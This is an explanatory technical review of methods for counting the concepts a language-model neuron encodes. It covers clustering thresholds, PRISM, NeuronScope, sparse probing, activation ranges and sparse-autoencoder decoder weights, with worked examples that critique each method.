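Grouping requires some measure of how similar two texts are. Comparing their meaning is not enough, because two texts with different meanings can activate a neuron for the same reason, as when a neuron for commas fires on both recipes and court rulings.

Foote instead compares the inputs that the neuron itself receives. If h is the vector that enters the MLP layer on the most strongly activating token, and w contains the neuron's input weights, the text's neuron embedding is

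e = h ⊙ w

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The sum of the entries of e is the neuron's activation before the offset and the activation function. The embedding therefore shows how much each coordinate of the input contributes. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

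Suppose a neuron has weights w = (2, 2, 0), so the last coordinate of its input doesn't affect its activation. Text A has the input (3, 0, 5) and text B has (0, 3, 5), and the neuron's activation is 6 on both. The distance between the inputs is only 0.26 because they share the last coordinate. The neuron embeddings are (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0), with a distance of 1, so the two texts count as different.

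Foote found that, across all neurons of GPT-2 small, the embeddings gave tighter and better separated groups than the inputs alone. The typical distance within groups fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

One problem with this measure is that the number of groups it finds depends partly on the coordinates in which the model happens to store its vectors. The input comes from the residual stream, where no set of axes is special. In the example, we could replace the first two coordinates with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and change the weights to match. The neuron would compute the same thing, but both embeddings would now be (6, 0, 0), and the texts would fall into one group.

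### How the merging threshold changes the count

Foote groups the texts by hierarchical clustering. Each text starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the average distance between a text in one and a text in the other. Merging stops when no two groups are closer than a threshold, which Foote sets at 0.5. With this threshold, the texts that activate one neuron in layer 7 fell into six groups. Two of the groups concerned numbers of events, and a higher threshold would presumably have merged them.

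The number of concepts counted for a neuron depends heavily on the threshold. In an invented example, a neuron's texts have already merged into seven tight groups of equal size: French news, French recipes, Italian, years, days of the month, clock times and parts of the day. The table shows the distances at which these groups merge with each other.

| Merge | Distance | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
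| None | | 7 |
| French news with French recipes | 0.25 | 6 |
| Years with days of the month | 0.30 | 5 |
| Clock times with parts of the day | 0.35 | 4 |
| French with Italian | 0.55 | 3 |
| Dates with times of day | 0.60 | 2 |
| Languages with points in time | 0.90 | 1 |

If the distance between Italian and French is 0.52 for news and 0.58 for recipes, the average is 0.55, the figure in the fifth row.

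For the same texts and activations, a threshold of 0.2 gives the neuron seven concepts. A threshold of 0.5 gives it four (French, Italian, dates and times of day), and a threshold of 0.7 gives it two (Romance languages and points in time).

The right number depends on the purpose of the count. Polysemanticity usually means that a neuron's concepts are unrelated, and French and Italian are clearly related, so two would be a reasonable answer. The distances also support two, because the gap between the last two merges (0.60 and 0.90) is the largest in the table. Four or seven may be more useful for estimating how many separate latents a sparse autoencoder might use for this neuron's texts.

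Thresholds are also not comparable across methods. If another embedding model generally assigns smaller distances to the same texts, a threshold of 0.5 may merge all of them. It is therefore better to report the count at several thresholds than at one.

### PRISM

Kopf and colleagues avoid a merging threshold by fixing the number of groups. Their method, PRISM, works as follows for a single neuron:

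1. They cut or pad texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, to 512 tokens and rank them by the neuron's average activation. From the top 1%, between the 99th and the 100th percentile, they take 1,000 evenly spaced excerpts.
2. A sentence-embedding model converts each excerpt into a vector, so that excerpts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into k = 5 groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
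4. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation from each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a label for the group.
5. The embedding model converts the five labels into vectors τ₁ to τ₅. The polysemanticity score is their average cosine similarity over all ten pairs:

score = (1/10) Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(τᵢ, τⱼ)

A low score means that the labels are diverse, which Kopf and colleagues interpret as polysemanticity.

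With k = 5, k-means returns five groups whether the neuron encodes one concept or twenty, so the number of labels doesn't measure how many concepts it encodes. If the neuron encodes only one concept, the labels should be similar and the score high. With twenty, some concepts will share a group and others may not appear in any label. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed number of groups, the labels may not cover all the concepts, or even the most important ones. *PURE* (2024), which uses the same algorithm to split neurons of image models in two, includes a neuron that apparently had three meanings. Dividing its images into two groups did little to make the groups more uniform.

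The score can't be converted into a number of concepts either. Suppose two labels for the same concept have a similarity of 0.9 and two labels for different concepts have 0.3.

| How the five labels divide among concepts | Pairs with the same concept | Pairs with different concepts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 + 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 3 + 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.54 |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.42 |
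| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.30 |

The score measures diversity rather than the number of concepts. Two concepts can give a score of 0.66 or 0.54, depending on how many of the five groups each one occupies, and five moderately similar concepts, such as five sports, could also give 0.66.

### Do the labels describe the neuron?

The score is only informative if the labels are accurate. To test a label, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that contain the concept and compared the neuron's activations on them with those on 1,000 unrelated texts. The comparison gives the probability that a text with the concept activates the neuron more than an unrelated text does. For a useless label, this probability would be about 0.5.

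The experiment covered 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL and 60 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 20 from each of three layers. Two checks repeated the procedure for GPT-2 XL, one with randomly drawn texts shuffled among the groups and the other with labels taken from other neurons.

| | Best of the five labels | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 XL, random texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 XL, labels from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
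| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The single explanations of Bills and colleagues reached 0.64 on the same GPT-2 XL neurons. The best PRISM label scores much higher, partly because it is the best of five. Even the best of five labels from other neurons reaches 0.65. But the number of labels doesn't explain the whole advantage, because PRISM reaches 0.75 with only one label per neuron (k = 1).

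With more groups, the best label improved further, to 0.88 at k = 10, while the average fell from 0.75 at k = 1 to 0.61. Kopf and colleagues explain that larger values of k split coherent patterns into groups that barely differ. This suggests that the texts that activate a GPT-2 XL neuron often form fewer than five distinct groups, although the averages can't show how many neurons this applies to.

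The results for Llama are much weaker. The average label scores 0.52 (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.55), so it may be no better than chance. The labels of a Llama neuron were also hardly more similar to each other than labels drawn at random from different neurons. Kopf and colleagues infer from this that the labels for Llama's neurons are more diverse than those for other models, which is true, but labels that fail to describe a neuron will also be diverse. One of the better labels for a Llama neuron refers to "end-of-sequence tokens", which could be a by-product of padding short texts to 512 tokens.

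The values also depend on which model writes the test texts. When Kopf and colleagues replaced Gemini with other models at this step, the value for the best label in GPT-2 XL fell from 0.85 to between 0.58 and 0.71. It was still higher than the value for the single explanations in each case, so the ranking of the methods seems more reliable than the values.

Each label is also tested separately, so several labels can pass without representing distinct concepts. In GPT-2 XL, OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 of layer 47 as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM produced labels for quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. All three had values of 0.98 or 0.99. Texts that match any of these labels might activate the neuron for the same reason, for example because they contain the word "a". Showing that the concepts are distinct would require testing texts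 about quantities and opinions that contain no indefinite articles.

Kopf and colleagues also tested whether the range of activations they sampled from affects label accuracy in GPT-2 XL. Labels from the top quarter were as accurate as those from the top 1%, at 0.85 for the best and 0.65 for the average. Labels from the lowest quarter reached only 0.69 and 0.53, about the same as labels from random texts.

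### Comparing the score with human judgement

In a small study by Kopf and colleagues, seven students from two institutions did the labelling themselves. They received five groups of 20 excerpts for each of eight units, which included both neurons and SAE latents. The students wrote a label for every group and then rated how similar each unit's five labels were on a scale from 0 to 1. This took them 140 minutes on average.

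The students' ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, PRISM's score was 0.38 and the human rating was 0.40. Both values were high for an SAE latent whose groups all related to time. This supports using label similarity as a substitute for human judgement of diversity, but eight units are too few to say how often PRISM's scores and human ratings would disagree. The students also rated groups that PRISM had already formed, so the study can't show whether a person would have divided the texts into the same groups, or even into five groups.

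PRISM's sampling, grouping and labelling steps take about nine minutes per neuron on one A100 graphics processor. Running them on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take more than five years of processor time, not including the time to test the labels.

### NeuronScope

Liu and colleagues report a count of concepts per neuron. Their method, NeuronScope, searches two corpora, one of chatbot conversations and one of web pages, for the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. GPT-4o then writes several general explanations of what activates the neuron and, in a separate step, splits them into conditions that each describe a single trigger, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'."

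An embedding model turns these conditions into vectors. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups vectors that lie close together and treats isolated ones as noise. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Liu and colleagues set the minimum group size to 2 and count the groups. The table shows the average number of groups per neuron. The layers are 5, 10, 20 and 31 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5, 9, 18 and 25 in the other two models.

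| Model | First layer tested | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.05 | 5.53 | 4.70 | 4.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.48 | 2.49 | 2.22 | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.26 | 2.42 |

Liu and colleagues calculated these averages from the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, not from typical neurons. It is unclear whether these neurons encode more or fewer concepts than others, since a single very common concept can make a neuron active often.

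PRISM groups texts, so one can count the texts in each group. NeuronScope instead groups descriptions written by GPT-4o, and a concept gets its own group if GPT-4o describes it at least twice in similar words. HDBSCAN may discard a concept as noise if GPT-4o mentions it only once, and may split a concept into several groups if GPT-4o describes it in several ways.

Both problems seem to occur with neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for which Liu and colleagues show every step. GPT-4o wrote three explanations, which it split into 16 conditions. The clustering produced six groups:

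- symbols such as "#", or empty or oddly placed braces, in code
- the plus sign, as in records of changes to code
- "#" in Python comments
- faulty code
- incomplete code
- the beginning of a line of comments

At least two of these groups overlap, because Python comments begin with "#", and faulty and incomplete code are closely related. A person might well merge the six groups into three. The six groups also leave out calculation, although one of GPT-4o's three explanations was entirely about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute" and yielded two of the 16 conditions.

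Another neuron in the same layer has three nested descriptions: the name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri. An older, single description of this neuron lists Rolla with Corvallis, Pullman and other American towns, and mentions universities as a typical context. The neuron may well encode only one concept, university towns.

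After the grouping, GPT-4o revises each group's description up to five times to improve its predictions of the neuron's activations. These revisions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. They don't change the number of groups, so the better predictions are not evidence that this number is right.

### Do neurons in Llama really encode more concepts?

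According to NeuronScope, neurons in Llama-3.1-8B encode about twice as many concepts as those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The gap is much larger than the differences between layers of the same model, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still come from the method.

One reason for doubt is that the standard implementation of HDBSCAN, which Liu and colleagues cite, never returns exactly one group by default. If all descriptions of a neuron are alike, the algorithm either finds two or more groups among them or treats them all as noise. The only setting that Liu and colleagues report is the minimum group size. If they left the default in place, the lowest possible count above zero is two, even for a neuron with one concept. The averages for Gemma and Qwen, between 2.2 and 2.5, are close to this minimum. Many neurons in these models could have a single concept, in which case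 the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

Other features of the method could exaggerate the gap. With a minimum group size of 2, 16 conditions can form at most eight groups, and 8 conditions at most four. If GPT-4o wrote more or longer explanations for Llama's neurons, the count would tend to rise even if the neurons had the same number of concepts. Liu and colleagues don't report how many texts or conditions they used per neuron, so we can't correct for this.

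The share of neurons selected also differs between the models. Each layer has 14,336 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 9,216 in Gemma-2-2B and 9,728 in Qwen3-4B. The 200 most active neurons are therefore 1.4% of a layer in Llama and just over 2% in the other two.

The final descriptions also predict activations less well in Llama (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52) than in Gemma and Qwen (0.55 to 0.66). This is compatible with a real difference, since a neuron with more concepts is harder to describe. But if GPT-4o was just worse at explaining Llama's neurons, its explanations would probably vary more and fall into more groups.

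Model size doesn't convincingly explain the gap. Qwen3-4B is larger than Gemma-2-2B, but their neurons have almost the same average count (2.34 and 2.38 over the four layers). The PRISM results can't settle the question, because Kopf and colleagues didn't apply the method to neurons in Gemma or Qwen, and its labels for Llama were barely better than chance.

A fairer comparison would use randomly chosen neurons, the same number of texts and conditions for each, and a clustering algorithm that can return a single group. It would also have GPT-4o explain randomly drawn texts as a control. If those texts also gave five groups for Llama and two for Gemma, the gap would not be due to the neurons.

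## Testing a neuron against a list of known concepts

Researchers can also start with a list of concepts and texts labelled for each one, then test which concepts a neuron's activation helps to predict. If the activation helps to predict that a text is in French, French counts as one of the neuron's concepts. The labels fix the concepts in advance, so researchers don't have to decide how many groups a neuron's texts form, as they do when counting concepts from unlabelled text.

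However, the count can't exceed the length of the list, and it leaves out any concept that isn't listed. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would probably get a count of zero on a list of programming languages. The count can also be too high if entries on the list overlap. A neuron that responds to politics in general may be informative about "politician", "political party" and "election", which would give it a count of three.

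### Sparse probing

Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited the classifier to at most k neurons, which they call sparse probing. They tested over 100 concepts on seven Pythia models, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For one concept and one layer, the procedure is:

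1. Collect examples with and without the concept.
2. Record the activations of the layer's neurons on each example. For a property of a whole text, such as its language, average them over the text.
3. Choose k neurons. The simplest rule takes those with the largest difference between their mean activation on examples with the concept and on examples without it.
4. Train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on these k activations.
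5. Test it on examples that it has not seen.

With k = 1, the classifier estimates the probability of the concept as 1/(1 + e^−(wa + c)), where a is the neuron's activation and w and c are learned in training. It therefore predicts that the concept is present when the activation is above a cut-off, or below it if w is negative.

Gurnee and colleagues measure success by the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of examples with the concept that get a "yes". The table shows F1 averaged over models and concepts, using the best layer for each.

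| Neurons used (k) | Random neurons | Largest difference in means | Search for the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

One well-chosen neuron detects a concept almost as well as eight, but a random neuron also carries some information. For most of the concepts, between a tenth and a quarter of the examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would score only about 0.2 to 0.4. Counting the concepts per neuron therefore requires a minimum score, and a low minimum would count many neurons as encoding concepts to which they barely respond.

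Probing with larger values of k is more useful for measuring how many neurons represent a concept than how many concepts a neuron represents. If one neuron predicts a concept poorly and five predict it well, the model may represent the concept in superposition, or it may combine neurons for simpler concepts. For example, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model could represent a living female football player with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football". No single neuron would predict the combination well, even though each could be monosemantic.

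The result also depends on the choice of negative examples, which are the examples without the concept. If a researcher tests for politicians and uses only random words as negative examples, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well. If the negative examples are all names of other people, a neuron that responds to political content in general will score well. The researcher needs both kinds of negative example to distinguish these neurons from one that responds specifically to politicians.

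### A neuron for French and a neuron for many phrases

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the language of a text, using parliamentary proceedings in nine European languages. In the smallest model they found a neuron that is active on French text and little else, so its concept count on this list of languages is one. When they set its activation to zero, the model's loss rose by an average of 8% on French texts and hardly changed on others.

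Gurnee and colleagues think the neuron encodes only one concept, but stress that this is hard to prove. In other languages, the neuron also fires on French names and words closely associated with France, which could count as part of the same concept or as a second one. It may also respond to something too rare to show up in random samples of text.

A short list can be misleading for other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The negative examples contained only one of the two words, such as "prime" followed by a word other than "factors". Many individual neurons distinguished a compound from these examples almost perfectly, which suggested that each compound had its own neuron.

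In a much larger body of text, one neuron in the 70-million-parameter model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and a huge variety of other unrelated n-grams (short sequences of tokens). Almost none of these were on the list, so using the list would count far fewer concepts than the neuron encodes.

Reading the texts with the highest activations would not have helped. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's top 20 examples were German words that begin with "Schönhe", so a reader would probably have concluded that the neuron responds to a German word.

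Probing scores can also overstate how reliably a neuron indicates a concept in ordinary text, because the concept is much more common in the probing dataset. Suppose a neuron fires on 99% of examples with a concept and 1% of those without it. If 20% of the examples have the concept, as in the compound-word dataset, 96% of the examples the neuron fires on have it. If the concept occurs in one of every 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, that share falls to 9%.

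Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section titles. The neuron probably encodes a single broader concept, titles, so a low share of correct activations doesn't always mean that a neuron is polysemantic.

### Differences between layers and model sizes

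In the Pythia models, neurons that responded to many n-grams were typical of the early layers, and neurons that responded to broad properties, such as a text's language, were most common in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early layers combine tokens into meaningful units such as "social security". Although there are far more such units than neurons, they seldom interfere, because only one n-gram of a given length can end at a given token. Three neurons in the same layer of the 1-billion-parameter model each responded to "social security" and to many other things, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other text examined.

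Neurons in the first quarter of the layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as a simple model of superposition predicts. This evidence is indirect because other causes could produce the same pattern.

It's unclear whether the difference between layers holds in newer models. Liu and colleagues counted concepts per neuron in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found about as many in the earliest layer they tested, which is in the first quarter of each model, as in the later ones. However, their method only examines the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, so it would miss most of the n-grams that activate a neuron like the one above.

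Removing a single French neuron raised the loss on French texts by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Single neurons predicted programming languages and facts about people better in larger models, but their predictions of part of speech and compound words changed little with model size.

A larger model may also replace one broad neuron with several specific ones, such as separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, in code and in angry posts. A test for "all capitals" would then find no single neuron that predicts the concept well, although each specific neuron may be easier to interpret than the broad one. Using the same list for models of different sizes can therefore make the larger model's neurons look worse.

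These results come from a single family of models trained on the same data. Even the largest model is small by today's standards, so the results are best treated as historical, although Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to hold for the leading models of the time.

### When two classes share their most active neurons

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues use the classes of labelled datasets as their list of concepts. They call a neuron salient for a class if its mean absolute activation on that class's texts is in the top 30%, and polysemantic if it is salient for more than one class.

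They use "neurons" to mean components of the residual stream, which Gurnee and colleagues deliberately avoid doing. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so we should expect its components to mix features even without superposition.

In GPT-2, the two classes of IMDB film reviews share more than 60% of their salient components, over twice the overlap expected by chance. Each class has 230 salient components out of 768, so about 69 would be shared by chance, but at least 138 are. This excess has several explanations that don't involve unrelated concepts.

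A component whose activation is about +5 on positive reviews and −5 on negative ones encodes a single property, sentiment. Its mean absolute activation is about 5 for both classes, so it can be salient for both and count as polysemantic. A component whose activation is always around 10 is also salient for both classes, although its activation doesn't vary with sentiment.

Haider and colleagues show an example of the second case in GPT-2. One component is among the top 5% for all four classes of a news dataset, and its activations for these classes overlap completely. By their definition it encodes four concepts, but its activation can't be used to tell any of them apart.

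Positive and negative film reviews share a topic, a style and much of their vocabulary, so finding the same components active on both is weak evidence that unrelated concepts share components.

This definition also doesn't give a useful average count, because the average depends only on the number of classes in the dataset, not on what the model has learned. Exactly 30% of the components always count as salient for each class, so the average component is salient for 0.3 times the number of classes. That is 0.6 concepts per component for IMDB, which has two classes, and 4.2 for DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries with 14 classes.

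### Activation ranges

Haider and colleagues found that a component's activations often fall in different ranges for different classes. For each class, the activations are roughly normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They assign each class the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, which contains about 99% of a normal distribution.

The detailed results on overlap between classes are mixed, although the abstract calls the overlap minimal. In Llama-3.2-3B, with all datasets combined, 43% of pairs of classes overlapped by less than a quarter and 18% by more than three quarters. On a dataset of six emotions, 4% of pairs overlapped by less than a quarter and 42% by more than three quarters. In GPT-2, the classes were hard to tell apart in early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

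To test whether the ranges affect the model's predictions, Haider and colleagues tried to make it fail on one target class without affecting the others. They set the salient components to zero, either on every input or only when a component's activation fell within the target class's range. Here they treated the top 50% of components in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B as salient. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

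| Model and dataset | Target class, always zero | Target class, zero in range | Other classes, always zero | Other classes, zero in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
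| Llama, DBpedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Restricting the change to a range damaged the target class about as much and the other classes less. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 7.0 to about 8 instead of about 12.

In Llama, however, the other classes still lost between 48 and 66 points. Some harm is unavoidable with ranges this wide. If the means of two classes are two standard deviations apart, the range of one contains 69% of the other's activations. The share falls below 1% only when the means are about five standard deviations apart. Part of the improvement may come just from changing fewer activations. A comparison with randomly placed ranges could test this.

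The interventions on IMDB give little evidence that the shared components encode two concepts. Setting GPT-2's salient components for one class to zero reduced accuracy on that class by 94 points but raised accuracy on the other by 5 points. This doesn't prove that the components are irrelevant to the other class, because a model that stops giving one of two labels will tend to give the other.

Concepts with separate activation ranges can still be related. A neuron that tracks how formal a text is might have low activations on chat messages, medium ones on news and high ones on contracts. The three classes would have separate ranges even though the neuron encodes only one feature.

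### How the threshold changes the count

Many methods for counting a neuron's concepts treat the neuron as on if its activation exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. If different concepts produce different ranges of activation, the count depends on the threshold chosen. The table shows a hypothetical MLP neuron of the kind used in newer models, whose activations can be negative. The neuron's activations for each concept are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean on ordinary text is 0. A concept counts if the activation exceeds the threshold on at least half of that concept's texts.

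| Concept | Mean activation | Texts above 1 | Texts above 3 | Texts above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess notation | 8 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Legal Latin | 6.5 | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Recipes | 5 | 100% | 98% | 16% |
| Weather reports | 3.5 | 99% | 69% | 1% |
| Spanish | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 0% |
| Python code | −4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Concepts counted** | | **5** | **4** | **2** |

The neuron and the texts are the same in every column. Python code is not counted at any threshold, although the neuron's activations on it are far from those on ordinary text. Ignoring the sign would add it at a threshold of 3 and raise the count to five. If the test required only 10% of a concept's texts, the count at a threshold of 6 would be three instead of two.

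An on/off count also discards information that distinguishes the concepts. At a threshold of 3, the neuron is on for both chess notation and recipes, but a threshold of 6.5 would correctly sort 93% of these texts by concept.

A sparse probe with k = 1 chooses the best cut-off for each concept, but has a similar problem with concepts in the middle of the activation range. It can distinguish recipes from ordinary text with about 99% accuracy. But if the negative examples are texts on the other five concepts, in equal numbers, a cut-off at 4 finds 84% of the recipes, and only 27% of the texts it selects are recipes, because it also selects nearly all the chess and Latin. Selecting texts with activations between 4 and 6 finds 68% of the recipes and raises precision to 52%.

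Real MLP neurons can also have concepts in the middle of their activation range. The three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined for "social security" respond to that phrase more than to either word alone, but some unrelated inputs activate them even more strongly. Haider and colleagues' ranges may not transfer directly, though, because MLP neurons with ReLU or similar activation functions are close to zero on many texts, so their activations aren't normally distributed.

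It is more informative to report a neuron's whole distribution of activations for each concept and for ordinary text, along with counts at several thresholds, than to report a count at one threshold. Scores that compare whole distributions, such as the Jensen–Shannon separability score used to evaluate sparse autoencoders, don't need an on/off threshold.

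## Counting the sparse autoencoder features that share a neuron

A list of known concepts misses any concept that nobody put on it. An SAE doesn't need such a list, because it learns its latents without labels. If researchers train the SAE on the activations of an MLP layer's neurons, its decoder has one weight for each latent-neuron pair. These weights show which latents involve a given neuron, so researchers can count those latents without reading any text.

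### How latents spread over neurons

Let dᵢⱼ be the decoder weight of latent i on neuron j. The neuron's share of the latent is

sᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ² / Σₖ dᵢₖ²

where the sum runs over all neurons. The shares of one latent add up to 1. If a latent points exactly along one neuron's axis, that neuron has a share of 1. If it extends equally over 50 neurons, each has a share of 0.02.

Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, used these shares to sort latents into three groups. He had trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model. He called a latent dense if its ten largest shares added up to less than 0.35. He assigned a latent to a single neuron if its largest share was above 0.35 and the next nine added up to less than 0.1. The remaining latents formed a loose group spread over roughly ten neurons. By these cut-offs,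 he found that 92% of latents were dense.

The dense group is very broad. For a random direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the ten largest shares add up to only about 0.05. A latent for which they add up to 0.3 is far from random, but it still counts as dense. Nanda therefore also calculated the kurtosis of each latent's decoder weights. If the weights average about zero, this is

κ = N Σⱼ sᵢⱼ²

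where N is the number of neurons. It is about 3 for a random direction, N/m for a latent that extends equally over m neurons, and N for a latent on a single neuron. Almost all latents had a higher kurtosis than random directions, and the highest values were around 1,700, not far below the maximum of 2,048. So even most of the dense latents favour some neurons over others.

Nanda had expected many more latents to lie on a few neurons. He couldn't rule out that the model's features do lie on a few neurons and that the SAE adds noise to their directions.

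Rare latents can also inflate the count. About 60% of the latents in this SAE were active on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens, and Nanda left them out of the analysis. Removing them hardly made the reconstruction worse. The whole dictionary has 8 latents per neuron, but only about 3.2 without the rare ones.

A latent with a large decoder weight on a neuron may not affect the model through that neuron. The 2,048 neurons in this model write to a residual stream with 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on the layer's output. Nanda found that a significant part of each latent's direction lies in these dimensions.

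### Decoder or encoder weights?

An SAE also has encoder weights, and using them can change which neurons appear to be shared. Take two neurons and two features with strengths f and g. The first feature has the direction (1, 0) and the second has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the activations are

a₁ = f + 0.6g  and  a₂ = 0.8g

To recover f, the encoder has to remove the second feature's contribution to neuron 1:

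f = a₁ − 0.75a₂

The encoder needs only neuron 2 to recover g, since g = a₂/0.8. Counting decoder weights gives two features on neuron 1 and one on neuron 2, while counting encoder weights gives one on neuron 1 and two on neuron 2.

Nanda chose the decoder because he expects it to be closer to the direction in which the model represents the feature. Training pushes the encoder toward the best direction for detecting the feature, which depends on what else interferes. The two differed considerably in his SAE, with a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights, excluding the rare latents.

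### A neuron with 475 latents

Evan Anders (2024), in *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, counted latents for each neuron of a two-layer, 33-million-parameter language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The SAE reconstructs the activations of the second layer's MLP and has 32,768 latents, of which about 30 are active on an average token. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by about 25%, compared with 115% for setting them to zero.

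For each latent, Anders found the neuron with the largest squared decoder weight. Many neurons had the largest weight for only a handful of latents, but neuron 703 had it for 475, or 1.4% of the dictionary. Roughly half of those 475 latents were active on at least one in 1,000 tokens, and the rest were active less often.

He then read the ten strongest activations for two groups of these latents, about 100 with the largest activations and 50 that pointed most strongly towards neuron 703. The first group was fairly easy to label. Some responded to the opening "Once upon a time", some to the moral of a story, and others to excitement, verbs ending in "-ing" or objects in a particular context. But these latents pointed only weakly towards neuron 703, and the ones that pointed strongly towards it were harder to interpret.

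We can't conclude from this count that neuron 703 encodes 475 concepts. A latent counts towards neuron 703 whenever that neuron has the largest share in it, even if that share is only 3% and the other 97% is spread across other neurons. Several latents can also represent nearly the same concept. Anders found more than one for "Once upon a time" and many for the moral of a story.

### The average says nothing about the model

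Every latent has exactly one top neuron. If we add up the counts of all neurons, we get the number of latents, M, so the mean count per neuron is always

M / N

This would be true whatever the model had learned, even if every decoder weight were random. In Nanda's SAE the mean is 8 because he chose 16,384 latents for 2,048 neurons, and it would be 16 with twice as many latents.

Anders doesn't state how many neurons the TinyStories layer has, but it must have at least 3,000. He reports latents with a kurtosis above 3,000, and under the formula above, kurtosis can't exceed the number of neurons. The mean is therefore at most 11 latents per neuron.

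The differences in count between neurons carry information. If the latents pointed in random directions, each latent would be equally likely to have any given neuron as its top neuron. With a mean of 11, the counts would then have a standard deviation of about 3. Even the highest count among 3,000 neurons would be very unlikely to exceed 30, so a count of 475 can't be due to chance.

A high count could still be due to the scale of the neuron's activations. In many newer models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, σ(g)u, where g and u are different weighted sums of the layer's inputs. If we multiply the weights for u by 10 and divide the neuron's output weights by 10, the model computes the same thing. But the neuron's activations are now ten times as large, so a decoder needs weights ten times as large on this neuron to describe the same features. The neuron then becomes the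 top neuron for many more latents, although its role hasn't changed.

Anders doesn't report how large neuron 703's activations are compared with those of other neurons. Unusually large activations could explain much of its count. One could correct for scale by multiplying each decoder weight by the length of the neuron's output weight vector before calculating the shares.

### Counting with a weight threshold

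Instead of assigning each latent to one neuron, we can count every neuron whose share exceeds a threshold. Here is an invented layer with three neurons and six latents:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Latent 2 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Latent 3 | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Latent 4 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Latent 5 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Latent 6 | 3% | 45% | 52% |
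| **Latents with this neuron on top** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Latents with a share of at least 20%** | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Latents with a share of at least 50%** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 2 is the top neuron in only one latent, but at a threshold of 20% it takes part in more latents than any other neuron. It ranks a close second in several latents, which the first method doesn't count.

With a threshold, the mean is no longer fixed in advance. It is 4 at a threshold of 20% and 1.3 at 50%, compared with 2 for the top-neuron count. It still depends on the size of the dictionary, because it equals M/N times the mean number of neurons above the threshold per latent. Doubling the number of latents doubles the mean if the new latents spread over neurons like the old ones. Only the mean number of neurons per latent describes how latents spread over neurons, so it is better to report it separately.

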